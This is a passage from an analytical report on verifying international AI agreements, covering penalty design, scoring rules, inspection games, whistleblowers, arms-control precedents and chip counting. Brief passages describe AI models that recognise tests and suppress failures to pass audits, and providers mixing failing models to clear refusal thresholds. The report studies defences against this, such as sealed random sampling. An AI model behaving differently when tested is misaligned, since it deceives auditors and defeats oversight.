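| Chance of penalising a cheat falls from 50% to 15% | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| Chance of penalising an honest developer rises from 6% to 20% | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| Staying out is worth 0.25 instead of nothing | 1.02 | 0.50 |

The window closes when the gain from cheating exceeds about 1.95, the chance of penalising a cheat falls below about 16%, the chance of a wrongful penalty exceeds about 19%, or staying out is worth more than about 0.22. The last limit is the most worrying because a developer outside the agreement can do openly what a cheat does in secret. Staying out could therefore be worth nearly as much as cheating, which gains 0.35 in the example. An agreement may have to make staying out less attractive, for instance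 by denying chips to non-members.

Membership also becomes more valuable as others join. In the example, V is 0.80 multiplied by the share of frontier AI capacity that is inside the agreement and credibly verified, and that share starts at 60%. At a penalty of 1.46, joining is worthwhile only if the share exceeds 36%. The first few developers to join would be worse off unless they could make their membership conditional on others joining.

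Unlike a heavier penalty, better detection deters cheating without discouraging honest developers from joining. The smallest penalty that deters cheating grows without limit as the chance of penalising a cheat approaches the chance of penalising an honest party. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) formally proves a similar result for insurance: no finite penalty makes honesty the best choice if the insurer has no chance of detecting a profitable false report. The insurer can improve its checks, stop accepting that kind of report, or tolerate the lie. Negotiators have the same options for any declaration they cannot check.

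### Lower penalties for those who confess

A developer that has already broken a rule, or whose model has caused an accident, must decide whether to own up. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out what an authority should charge those who do. Suppose it examines a party with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *s* if it finds a violation. A violator that keeps quiet expects to pay *ps*, so it will confess if the reduced penalty *r* satisfies

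*r* ≤ *ps*.

With a penalty of €100 million and a 30% chance of examination, a violator will pay up to €30 million to confess. If the authority charges €30 million, a violation costs the same on average whether or not the violator confesses, so deterrence doesn't change. But the authority no longer has to examine violators who confess. If 200 of 1,000 companies confess, examinations fall from 300 to 240. Violators who dislike risk also gain, because they pay a known sum instead of risking the full penalty.

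At a penalty of 1.46, a developer that cheats and stays silent expects to pay 0.73, so it will confess if the charge for confessing is no more than 0.73. The charge must also exceed about 0.54. Otherwise, a developer could cheat, confess, keep the proceeds and be better off than if it had complied.

A discount for self-reporting cannot replace detection. If the chance of examination is 2%, a €100 million penalty amounts to an expected penalty of €2 million, so violators who report can be charged no more than that, which deters very little. If there is no chance of examination, only a free pardon will bring confessions. In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, the harm is fixed by the time anyone reports it. But a prompt report of a stolen model might allow others to limit the damage, which could justify a larger discount even if it weakens deterrence somewhat.

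*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends safe harbours, a form of legal protection, for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith, on condition that auditors follow established best practices. These safe harbours would not reduce the penalty for a developer that confesses, but they could encourage confessions indirectly. Outsiders who can investigate without fear of a lawsuit are more likely to find violations, and a developer that expects discovery has more reason to come forward first.

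### Rewards for accurate forecasts

A penalty for false declarations suits claims that are plainly true or false, such as the number of chips at a site. Other claims are about probabilities. For instance, a developer may believe there is a 30% chance that testers will get its model to complete a dangerous task. A proper scoring rule penalizes forecasters so that they expect the smallest penalty when they report what they really believe.

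The quadratic rule charges (*r* − *y*)², where *r* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a forecaster whose true belief is *p*, the expected charge is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

A developer that believes the probability is 30% and reports 30% expects a charge of 0.21. If it reports 10%, it expects a charge of 0.25. Reporting anything other than its true belief raises its expected charge.

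Regulators want to act on the forecast, but a scoring rule can stop producing honest answers when the forecast also decides what the forecaster is allowed to do. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyses this problem. Suppose a regulator permits release only if the forecast is 20% or lower. A developer that believes 30% can report 20% and increase its expected charge by only 0.01. To remove the incentive to lie, the regulator would have to multiply all charges by more than 100 times the value of the release. For a developer that believes 21%, the multiplier would have to exceed 10,000 times that value. Forecasts would therefore cluster at or just below the threshold.

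The same problem arises when a company describes how customers use its AI system, and an auditor tests the system on the declared mix of uses. The company can pass more easily by overstating the share of easy uses. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss 2026) proposes comparing the declaration with actual traffic and charging the company a quadratic score multiplied by a weight λ. If certification is worth *V* to the company, the distance between its declared mix and the true one is at most √(*V*/λ). Quadrupling the weight halves this limit, but no finite weight guarantees complete honesty. A small enough lie usually still benefits the company, because the gain from a very small lie is proportional to its size, while the charge grows with the square of its size.

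A regulator could tolerate a small, known error. The greater obstacle is that scoring a report requires an outcome to compare it with. *Conformance as a Distribution* tests its scheme only on synthetic data, and the scheme depends on records from cloud companies and other platforms. Those records would not exist for a secret military system. For cases with no outcome to check, economists have designed methods such as peer prediction, which scores one person's report against the reports of others. These methods work less well when the reporters can agree on a story beforehand, as the staff of a state laboratory could.

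### Mixing bad models to pass

Providers can easily game some rules even if every test is fair. Singh and colleagues study a regulator that can observe only a model's outputs and wants all compliant providers in the market and no others. A provider pays a fee to enter and then chooses a licence whose value depends on how its model performs in tests. Ideally, on average, no licence is worth more than the fee to a non-compliant provider, and at least one is worth more to each compliant provider, so only the compliant ones choose to enter.

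Singh and colleagues prove that such licences exist if and only if the non-compliant test results form a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so a model exactly on the boundary fails.

A rule might require a model to refuse more than 80% of dangerous biology requests and more than 80% of dangerous hacking requests. One model refuses all the biology requests but only 65% of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse, so both break the rule. A company that sends each request to one of the two at random will refuse 82.5% of each kind and pass, without improving either model. The regulator cannot close this loophole by banning such results, because an honest developer with a single model that refuses 82.5% of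 each kind would produce the same evidence.

The regulator could instead tighten the rule until no mixture of failing models can pass. In this example, the two refusal rates would have to average more than 90%, which would exclude an honest developer whose model refuses 85% of both kinds of request. A rule that sets a minimum average from the start has no such loophole, but it lets a high refusal rate in one area offset a low one in the other.

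Safety rules are often checklists, and Singh and colleagues warn that a set of tests can fail the condition even if each test meets it alone. Negotiators could check the whole set before they agree on a text. But the theorem assumes that the provider knows how its own model behaves and wants to sell it, and that the tests sample the model's ordinary behaviour. It therefore offers little help with a state that keeps its models off the market, or with a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

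### Random inspection

A verifier with few inspectors has to decide where to send them, and a developer that can predict their visits will cheat elsewhere. Inspection games model this problem. The inspector and the violator each choose without knowing the other's move, and the inspector usually does best by choosing at random.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and detects 80% of the faults in those it inspects. The chance of catching a given fault in one audit is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%. Over three audits it is 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%. Automated checks could raise the detection rate cheaply, and inspectors could concentrate on the places where faults are most likely. The calculation assumes that the fault persists from year to year, but a secret 100-day training run might begin and end between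 two annual visits.

In these games, higher penalties can lead to fewer inspections without reducing violations. Suppose a violator gains 2 if no inspector comes and loses 8 if one does. The violator breaks even at a 20% chance of inspection. If the loss rises to 18, the break-even chance falls to 10%. An inspectorate that wants to save money will then halve its visits, and violations will be as common as before, because their frequency depends on the inspectorate's incentives. If a visit costs the inspectorate 1 and catching a violation is worth 10, it has no reason to visit once fewer than 10% of parties are cheating.

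The literature review in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports that higher punishment did reduce inspection in laboratory experiments, but that offenders also responded to penalties more than the theory predicts. Heavier penalties may therefore deter some violations even if inspectors inspect less. A treaty that fixes a minimum number of inspections would also prevent the inspectorate from cutting back below that number.

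Random selection also helps when AI models can recognise a test. Suppose a model fails in 10% of real uses, recognises 80% of test questions and avoids 90% of its usual failures on those. It will fail only 2.8% of the test questions, and would pass if the limit were 5%. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss proposes that an auditor secretly pick a random sample of real uses in advance and publish a cryptographic seal that fixes the choice without revealing it. The auditor opens the seal only after the model has acted, so the model cannot tell which uses count. The method needs an independent judge of the results and a developer willing to give an auditor access to real uses.

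### Insiders as a check

Inspectors see only the places they visit, but a secret project needs staff, and any of them could talk. If *n* people know about a violation and each reports it independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers publicly listed for several prominent models. OpenAI named 287 for GPT-4, including 85 core contributors, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. If all 287 GPT-4 contributors knew of a violation and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure would be 94%.

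| People who know | Chance of exposure if each reports with probability 1% | With probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 85 | 57% | 8% |
| 287 | 94% | 25% |
| 1,254 | Over 99% | 71% |

These counts may overstate the number of people who would know. An engineer can improve a model's code without learning that the training run is illegal, and a state can divide the work so that few people see the whole. But the lists leave out people who might notice something, such as builders, electricians and staff at suppliers. Defeating monitoring built into the chips would probably require specialists in hardware security. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students.

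The assumption of independence is the more serious problem, because a state that threatens one employee usually threatens them all. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the state silences everyone, and otherwise each person reports with probability 1%. With 287 people, this lowers the chance of exposure from 94% to 28%. Adding more people barely helps, because that chance can never exceed 30%. A large staff also makes false reports more likely. If each of 1,254 people on a compliant project has a 0.05% chance of making a false allegation, there is a 47% chance of at least one.

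Most proposals therefore focus on reducing the state's power to silence its staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that states periodically send relevant employees to a building that the verifier controls, since a state can tap phones and computers. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long they stayed. Employees could check their own part of a declaration on a closely supervised computer. This check might expose a false declaration even if the employees did not know about the violation. The parties would protect trade secrets by agreeing in advance on what employees may reveal.

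Scher and Thiergart would add guarantees of asylum, and they expect such programmes to be highly feasible within a year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* extends the idea to whistleblowers' families, whom a coercive state might use as hostages. A government that wanted to cheat could still stop its most important staff from travelling. This would look suspicious, but a state with genuine military secrets might do the same.

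Money can also encourage people to talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that their information helps to secure. Baker and colleagues report that it awarded about $600 million in 2023, which implies fines of between $2 billion and $6 billion. Rewards can therefore accompany many successful cases, but it is unclear from these figures how many of the whistleblowers would have come forward without payment, or how many violations nobody reported. Courts also protect American whistleblowers, and the fines fund their rewards. A secret state project would yield no fine to share, so the parties would need a separate fund, and whistleblowers would have to live somewhere they could safely spend the money. To discourage invented allegations, Baker and colleagues would pay only for allegations that the verifier can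 confirm independently.

Insiders who took part in a violation have a further reason to stay silent, because a report would incriminate them. In Angelucci and Han's model of corporate crime, an authority can deter more misconduct without more audits by promising employees who confess a smaller penalty than they could expect if they stayed silent. If employees are risk-neutral, the best policy in the model is a full amnesty, even though it makes the offence more tempting to them.

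Some insiders may report violations without a reward. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies partly on the possibility that people working on a forbidden project would fear the result. That motive is probably weaker among staff a state has chosen for loyalty. The number of potential witnesses may also fall as AI systems take over research and engineering. Baker and colleagues mention the possibility of training such systems to report violations, but somebody could remove that training, and the verifier would then depend on that person to come forward.

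### What replaces a fine between great powers

No court can make the United States or China pay a fine. A government can penalise its own companies under domestic reporting laws, but this doesn't help if the government itself ordered the violation. So the penalty between great powers has to be one the other side can impose by itself.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an agreement in which that penalty is a return to the race. In Gan's example, two countries pause AI development, and either can secretly resume. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race 1.0. A successful secret advance is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats and leaves the other with 0.6. If the other country discovers the advance in time, it resumes development, and both get 1.0. The threat to resume is credible because 1.0 is better than 0.6.

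Let *q* be the chance of discovery in time. Cheating does not pay if

1.0 × *q* + 3.2 × (1 − *q*) ≤ 2.5,

which requires *q* to be at least 32%. Monitoring can therefore deter a breach while missing most attempts. A government that wants assurance as well as deterrence would ask for more, since at that level 68% of attempts would succeed.

Under the participation condition, neither country in the example will spend more than 1.5 on verification, because that is how much more mutual restraint is worth than a race. Enough monitoring to deter a breach costs each country 0.86 at the start. This cost rises because the stock of computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that breaks the pause later catches up faster, leaving less time to detect the breach. The lagging country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. The agreement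 stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never enter it.

Gan describes the payoffs as illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts. The result still shows that deterrence is possible without a court, and that an agreement may need stronger verification over time just to keep the same deterrent effect. The model also assumes that every finding is true and that monitoring leaks no secrets. A court could order a mistaken fine to be repaid, but a mistaken return to the race lowers each country's payoff by 1.5 and may be hard to reverse. A graduated response could start by withholding chips or suspending some benefit of membership.

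### When the prize outweighs the penalty

If the first country to build a sufficiently advanced AI gained lasting dominance over the others, no penalty a rival could impose afterwards would matter. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that can develop such a system at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of acceleration, the countries are more likely to accelerate. When the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

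In Gan's model, the larger the prize for cheating, the more likely a verifier must be to discover it in time. The required probability is 83% if a successful secret advance is worth 10 instead of 3.2, and 97% if it is worth 50. When rivals are equally advanced, cheating puts one of them ahead at once. If any lead were decisive, there would be no time to respond, and Gan finds that no finite amount of monitoring would deter a breach. If a decisive lead took 12 months of full-speed progress to build, cooperation could last until month 12.4 of the pause in the example. If it took six months, the agreement could not start.

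The objection is therefore correct for prizes that are both enormous and quick to win. People disagree about whether advanced AI offers such a prize and how dangerous it would be to try to win it. In Gan's example, a secret advance carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If a government believed the risk exceeded 34%, it would gain less from cheating than from mutual restraint, even without monitoring. Better evidence about the danger could therefore deter cheating where a penalty cannot, provided that governments believe the evidence and respond to it. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's simulated race did not reliably do so.

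### Reports on what nobody has measured

Penalties can make a developer reveal what it knows, but they may discourage it from looking for dangers it would then have to report.

A scoring rule gives a developer some reason to look for dangerous abilities in its model. Suppose that a release is worth 10, that the regulator multiplies the quadratic charge by 20, and that the developer believes there is a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous ability. Without further tests, it expects a charge of 20 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 1.8. A conclusive test would remove that charge but would have a 10% chance of preventing the release, an expected loss of 1. The developer therefore gains by testing if the test costs less than 0.8. This incentive works only if the truth eventually comes out whether or not the developer tests, and a dangerous ability that nobody looks for may stay hidden until someone misuses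 it.

Tests also cover only some of a model's possible uses. deVadoss draws on an earlier result about a system whose tests miss some share of its real uses. In the worst case, a decision based on those tests falls short of the best possible decision by at least half that share, however precise the tests are elsewhere. If tests miss 20% of uses, the shortfall could be 10 extra failures per 100 tasks.

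An agreement could therefore ask developers to declare which tests they ran, on which version of a model and with what results, and accept "not tested" as an honest answer. A verifier can check such a record more easily than a claim that a model is safe. To stop developers from avoiding tests, the agreement could treat an untested model as if it had failed, which would make testing a condition of release. Developers would then have a strong reason to test, but also to choose tests that their models were likely to pass, so the parties would have to agree on which tests to require.

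## What past arms-control agreements show about declarations

Governments have reported on their own weapons and nuclear material since the 1950s, so the theory of honest reporting can be compared with what they did. Four cases are useful because they involved very different amounts of checking. In the test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963, the superpowers could not agree on how to check each other. Under a 1987 missile treaty, each let the other's inspectors into its bases. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention took each other's word, and inspectors in Iraq checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared.

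### The test-ban talks

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT), which would have prohibited every nuclear explosion. Tests in the air, under water or in space are hard to hide. But from far away, the only evidence of a deep underground test is its seismic waves, and earthquakes produce those too.

Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer to work out how to tell explosions from earthquakes. They had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). About ten earthquakes a day produce seismic waves of similar size to Rainier's. The only method they accepted was to check which way the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground should first rise at every distant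 station, while an earthquake should make it first drop at some of them.

Soviet experts thought that existing seismic stations would be enough. Western experts replied that staff at most stations could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires to reverse the recorded direction. The Western experts would not rely on readings from instruments that a potential violator controlled.

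The conference chose a network based on a British plan for 160 to 170 land posts. Its designer expected it to identify 90% of events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to investigate the rest, which Soviet experts estimated at 20 a year and American experts at 100.

The governments then spent years arguing about the number of inspections. In 1960 the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted 20. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, while the Soviet Union would consider two or three, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. They also disagreed about what the United States had offered. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had said eight to ten. Dean had made the remark in informal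 conversations without an interpreter, as the State Department's Office of the Historian recounts in *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

The assurance that inspections could give depended on the number of unexplained events. If inspectors chose at random among 20 events, three visits would give them a 15% chance of visiting any particular one, and seven visits a 35% chance. Among 100 events, the chances would be 3% and 7%. Seven visits therefore gave less assurance on the American estimate of the number of events than three did on the Soviet estimate. Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites, and a state that tested repeatedly would have run a greater risk of being caught. If five of the 20 events were secret tests, three random visits would have a 60% chance of reaching at least one of them, and seven a 92% chance.

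Soviet diplomats did make some real declarations in the test-ban talks. In January 1963 they gave the Americans a list of 73 permanent seismic stations, and later the noise levels at three sites where Moscow would accept automatic recorders, according to the Office of the Historian's *258. Editorial Note*. The Soviet side ended that round of talks on January 31. In July Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection on the grounds that it would help spies. Kimball and Boese report in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that he likened American assurances to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. The treaty signed in August banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground.

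The negotiators underestimated how well underground tests could be monitored. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor these tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, even though nobody had built the planned network. With that network, seismologists would have done about ten times better. By then states were testing underground freely, and they carried out more than 1,500 such tests over three decades.

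Some of those who judged the evidence had a stake in the result. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, announced that instruments had detected the Rainier underground test from no more than 400 km away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 km. The evidence for the new figure was also weak, because the Alaskan station that supplied it had recorded many signals of similar size that day. Better seismology might not have produced a full ban, since Kennedy won his military chiefs' support for the treaty by promising them an aggressive programme of underground tests.

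Even the treaty's easier prohibitions depended on both governments being willing to complain. Underground tests sometimes released radioactive gas that drifted across borders, but both superpowers escaped public criticism for these possible breaches, according to the National Security Archive (2013).

### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the most successful of the four. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Each gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases and kept it up to date. Inspectors compared the lists with what they found on site and watched the 2,692 missiles being destroyed. Each side also kept inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile factories to check what came out.

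A total ban made these declarations easier to verify, because a single banned missile found anywhere after the destruction deadline was a violation. Under a cap, finding one missile doesn't prove a violation unless the inspector also knows how many others there are. But even under a ban, the count of destroyed missiles shows that both sides gave up what they had listed, not that the lists were complete, so each government still needed its own satellites and spies.

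Inspectors also had to distinguish the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts developed a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

The United States and the Soviet Union both worried that inspectors under the INF Treaty would use their visits to study other weapons and factories. Vaynman and Volpe write in *Dual Use Deception* that setting an end date for the inspections helped limit that risk. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty.

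Inspections may not fully explain why the lists were honest, because the Cold War ended in the same years and neither side had much use for the missiles. Still, the parties lost the right to go and look when the inspections stopped, and the long dispute over the cruise missile shows why that right mattered.

New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023. Both countries said they would keep to the limits, but without inspections or data exchanges neither could easily confirm that the other was doing so, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies*. The treaty expired in February 2026.

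### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. Members promise to comply, exchange some information voluntarily and consult each other about suspected breaches.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly kept a large weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues stress that the convention's own procedures failed to detect the programme and that defectors exposed it. The first important defector reached Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect, and the Russian government admitted the programme only in 1992.

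Insiders did eventually reveal the truth, but very slowly. If only 1,000 people had understood the programme's purpose, and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance every year of telling a foreign government, the chance of 14 years of silence would have been less than one in a million. Either people were far less willing to talk than that, or, more likely, their chances of talking were not independent because the state was keeping all of them silent. A proposal that relies on whistleblowers in a closed country should be based on this record rather than on the number of people employed.

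In the 1990s members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, partly because inspectors might have learned the secrets of its biotechnology companies. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, also cites disputes over defensive research and export controls, and argues that the technology made the politics harder. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and its building may also house valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

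Commercial secrets do not always prevent inspections. The chemical industry had trade secrets and pressed for limits on what inspectors could do, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an inspectorate. Any member can request a challenge inspection of another member, which cannot refuse it. The inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification. These powers did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined.

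### Nuclear safeguards and Iraq

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons may produce nuclear fuel if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they use it peacefully. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it to see whether any is missing. In a 1967 memorandum that Vaynman and Volpe quote, an American official wrote that inspections were needed because foreign governments could often find out where a nuclear plant was, but usually not what went on inside it.

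Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material and reported nothing seriously wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. The programme had run for most of the 1980s, partly at a site the inspectors had been visiting. The earlier inspectors' accounts of the declared material were largely accurate, but the rules gave them little reason or right to look elsewhere.

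In 1997 the IAEA's governing board responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement. States that sign it must also report on research that doesn't involve nuclear material, the manufacture of key equipment and every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places and take samples from surfaces, where tiny particles may reveal undeclared work. Inspectors had previously checked mainly whether a declaration was correct, but under the Protocol they also try to find out whether it is complete. This corresponds to the search for undeclared data centres in Baker and colleagues' framework.

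The Additional Protocol applies only to states that accept it, and Iran had not done so when an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear work there in 2002. IAEA inspectors then investigated and found Iran in breach of its obligations. The tip and the inspections were both necessary, because the group could point to the sites but only inspectors could establish what Iran had done there. The IAEA could not impose a penalty itself and had to refer the matter to the Security Council.

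Many states have nevertheless accepted these visits. In the 1960s, West Germany feared that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal its nuclear technology. According to Vaynman and Volpe, West German officials also saw an advantage in inspections, which would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb and had given the Soviet Union no reason to attack.

### From four cases to twenty-nine

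Defectors, a war and an opposition group exposed the worst lies in these records, but routine inspections can also catch false declarations. In 1992, for instance, IAEA samples from North Korea showed that it had understated its plutonium production. The four cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot show how often states lie or how often inspectors catch them. Any such list omits programmes that nobody has discovered and violations that governments considered but abandoned because they expected to be caught.

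The four cases also cannot isolate the effect of inspection. The INF Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention differed in their inspections, but also in the number of parties, the military value of the weapons and the politics of the time. The cases do show that rivals sometimes open military sites to each other, and that a state can have a clean record at declared sites and still be violating an agreement.

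Vaynman and Volpe try to avoid the problem of selection by examining every technology with which modern states have armed themselves. They count 24 technologies and, because some changed over time, 29 cases. They rate each case on two variables:

- Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on physical appearance, on whether the two uses develop along different paths, on where and how people deploy them, and on how quickly one can become the other.
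- Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated.

In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, low distinguishability raises the minimum level of monitoring, and high integration raises the leakage that monitoring causes.

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
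| Low integration | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| High integration | Warships: agreements that states checked with their own intelligence | Space technology after 1970, cyber weapons, recent drones: no agreement |

A technology can move between these groups. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The United States demanded inspections of both, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

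In the late 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban weapons that attack satellites, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it was not a weapon. By 1984 the Reagan administration had concluded that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections of its space systems could reveal too much.

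Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of the 29 cases as strong support for their theory, one as moderate and five as neutral. This is better evidence than four examples, but less decisive than the score suggests. They rated both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. For the two mixed groups, the theory predicts only modest prospects for agreement, so the failed missile freeze and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both count as strong support. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology receive the same ratings, since both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the military uses are hard to distinguish. Yet only the chemical treaty provides for inspectors, so something besides the theory's two variables must explain the difference. Vaynman and Volpe also put the two technologies in different groups, despite their identical ratings.

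### Where large AI data centres fit

AI is not one of the 29 cases, and the data set excludes components such as microprocessors, but Vaynman and Volpe still apply their theory to AI. They argue that military AI will probably look like civilian AI unless inspectors can examine a system's inner workings, and that states will refuse such access because AI will be part of so many other military and commercial systems. They therefore expect arms control to fail and suggest agreements on behaviour instead, which parties can check by observing the effects of what others do. But a party would learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

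Their argument concerns military applications of AI. A large data centre needs a separate assessment, and the result depends on what a verifier has to determine. If the verifier has to determine whether the work inside is military, data centres score badly on all four aspects of distinguishability. A military model and a commercial one can use the same chips, training methods and building, and an operator can switch between them by starting a different job. But a compute threshold applies equally to military and civilian training, so a verifier has to know how large a run was. A site capable of a very large run is much easier to recognise than a site doing military work.

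Integration is harder to judge. AI as a whole has many uses and is getting cheaper, so it falls close to the difficult end of the range. The largest clusters are expensive and few organisations own them, but, as Daley warns, a single cluster may be used for both commercial and secret work. In this respect, a cluster is more like the biotechnology factory, which has valuable processes next door, than a nuclear plant, which reveals little about a country's other forces.

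In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear programmes need enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials that inspectors can visit, count or detect from a distance. AI, in his view, has no such signature. He argues that a data centre training a language model differs only in degree from one handling advertising or weather forecasts, and that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented machines looks from outside like running a weather forecast. He considers AI even harder to detect than biological weapons, since a biological programme may have to order recognisable DNA sequences or run large animal trials.

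Daley replies that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is an industrial installation. It needs a lot of electricity, cooling and networking equipment, and its chips come from a concentrated supply chain.

Much of this disagreement is about the size of the training run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment) in the data. Training Koonin's 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ threshold used earlier. At the same speed per chip, roughly 1,800 chips could do this in 100 days, compared with 29,000 for a run at the threshold. Koonin is probably right that outsiders would not notice the smaller run, and Daley is probably right that they could find the site of the larger one, but finding the site would not show them what the chips were computing. The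 same was true of the nuclear plants in the 1967 memorandum, which is why the IAEA sends inspectors.

Koonin's point about copying weakens the analogy more. Nuclear inspectors can compare the material that enters a plant with the material that leaves it, because nobody can duplicate plutonium. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in seconds, so inspectors cannot account for models in the same way. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm, but inspectors have no equivalent way to detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. Both objections are strong against a limit on what models can do but weaker against a limit on compute, because chips, like plutonium, are physical, and inspectors can count them.

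States could also make their data centres easier to inspect. They could reserve certain sites for large training runs and keep intelligence work and unrelated commercial services out of them, so that inspectors would learn less by accident. Missile silos are a partial precedent, since they made missiles easier to distinguish from space rockets, though nobody used them for that purpose. Companies would lose some freedom to move work between sites, and inspectors would still see a good deal of how a leading developer trains its models. Reserving sites also wouldn't help inspectors find undeclared ones. For that, they would need the right to look beyond the declared sites and some idea of where to go, just as inspectors needed both in Iraq before 1991.

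## What counting AI chips can and cannot reveal

Very few companies have the equipment and skills to make AI chips, so most proposals for limiting AI start with compute. The American company Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips. TSMC makes most of them with a process that probably only two or three factories can run, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory that AI chips need.

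Monitors at these few companies could record almost every new chip as it left the production line. Chips already in use are harder to account for. Governments probably know more than Epoch AI, which could locate only 15% of them. But even a 99% complete inventory would miss about 200,000 of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips.

### From chips to training runs

A chip count becomes an estimate of training compute through a simple multiplication:

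FLOP = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a real job achieves. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and runs them at 40% utilisation. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) in about three days, 10²⁵ in about 29 days and 3 × 10²⁵ in about 87 days.

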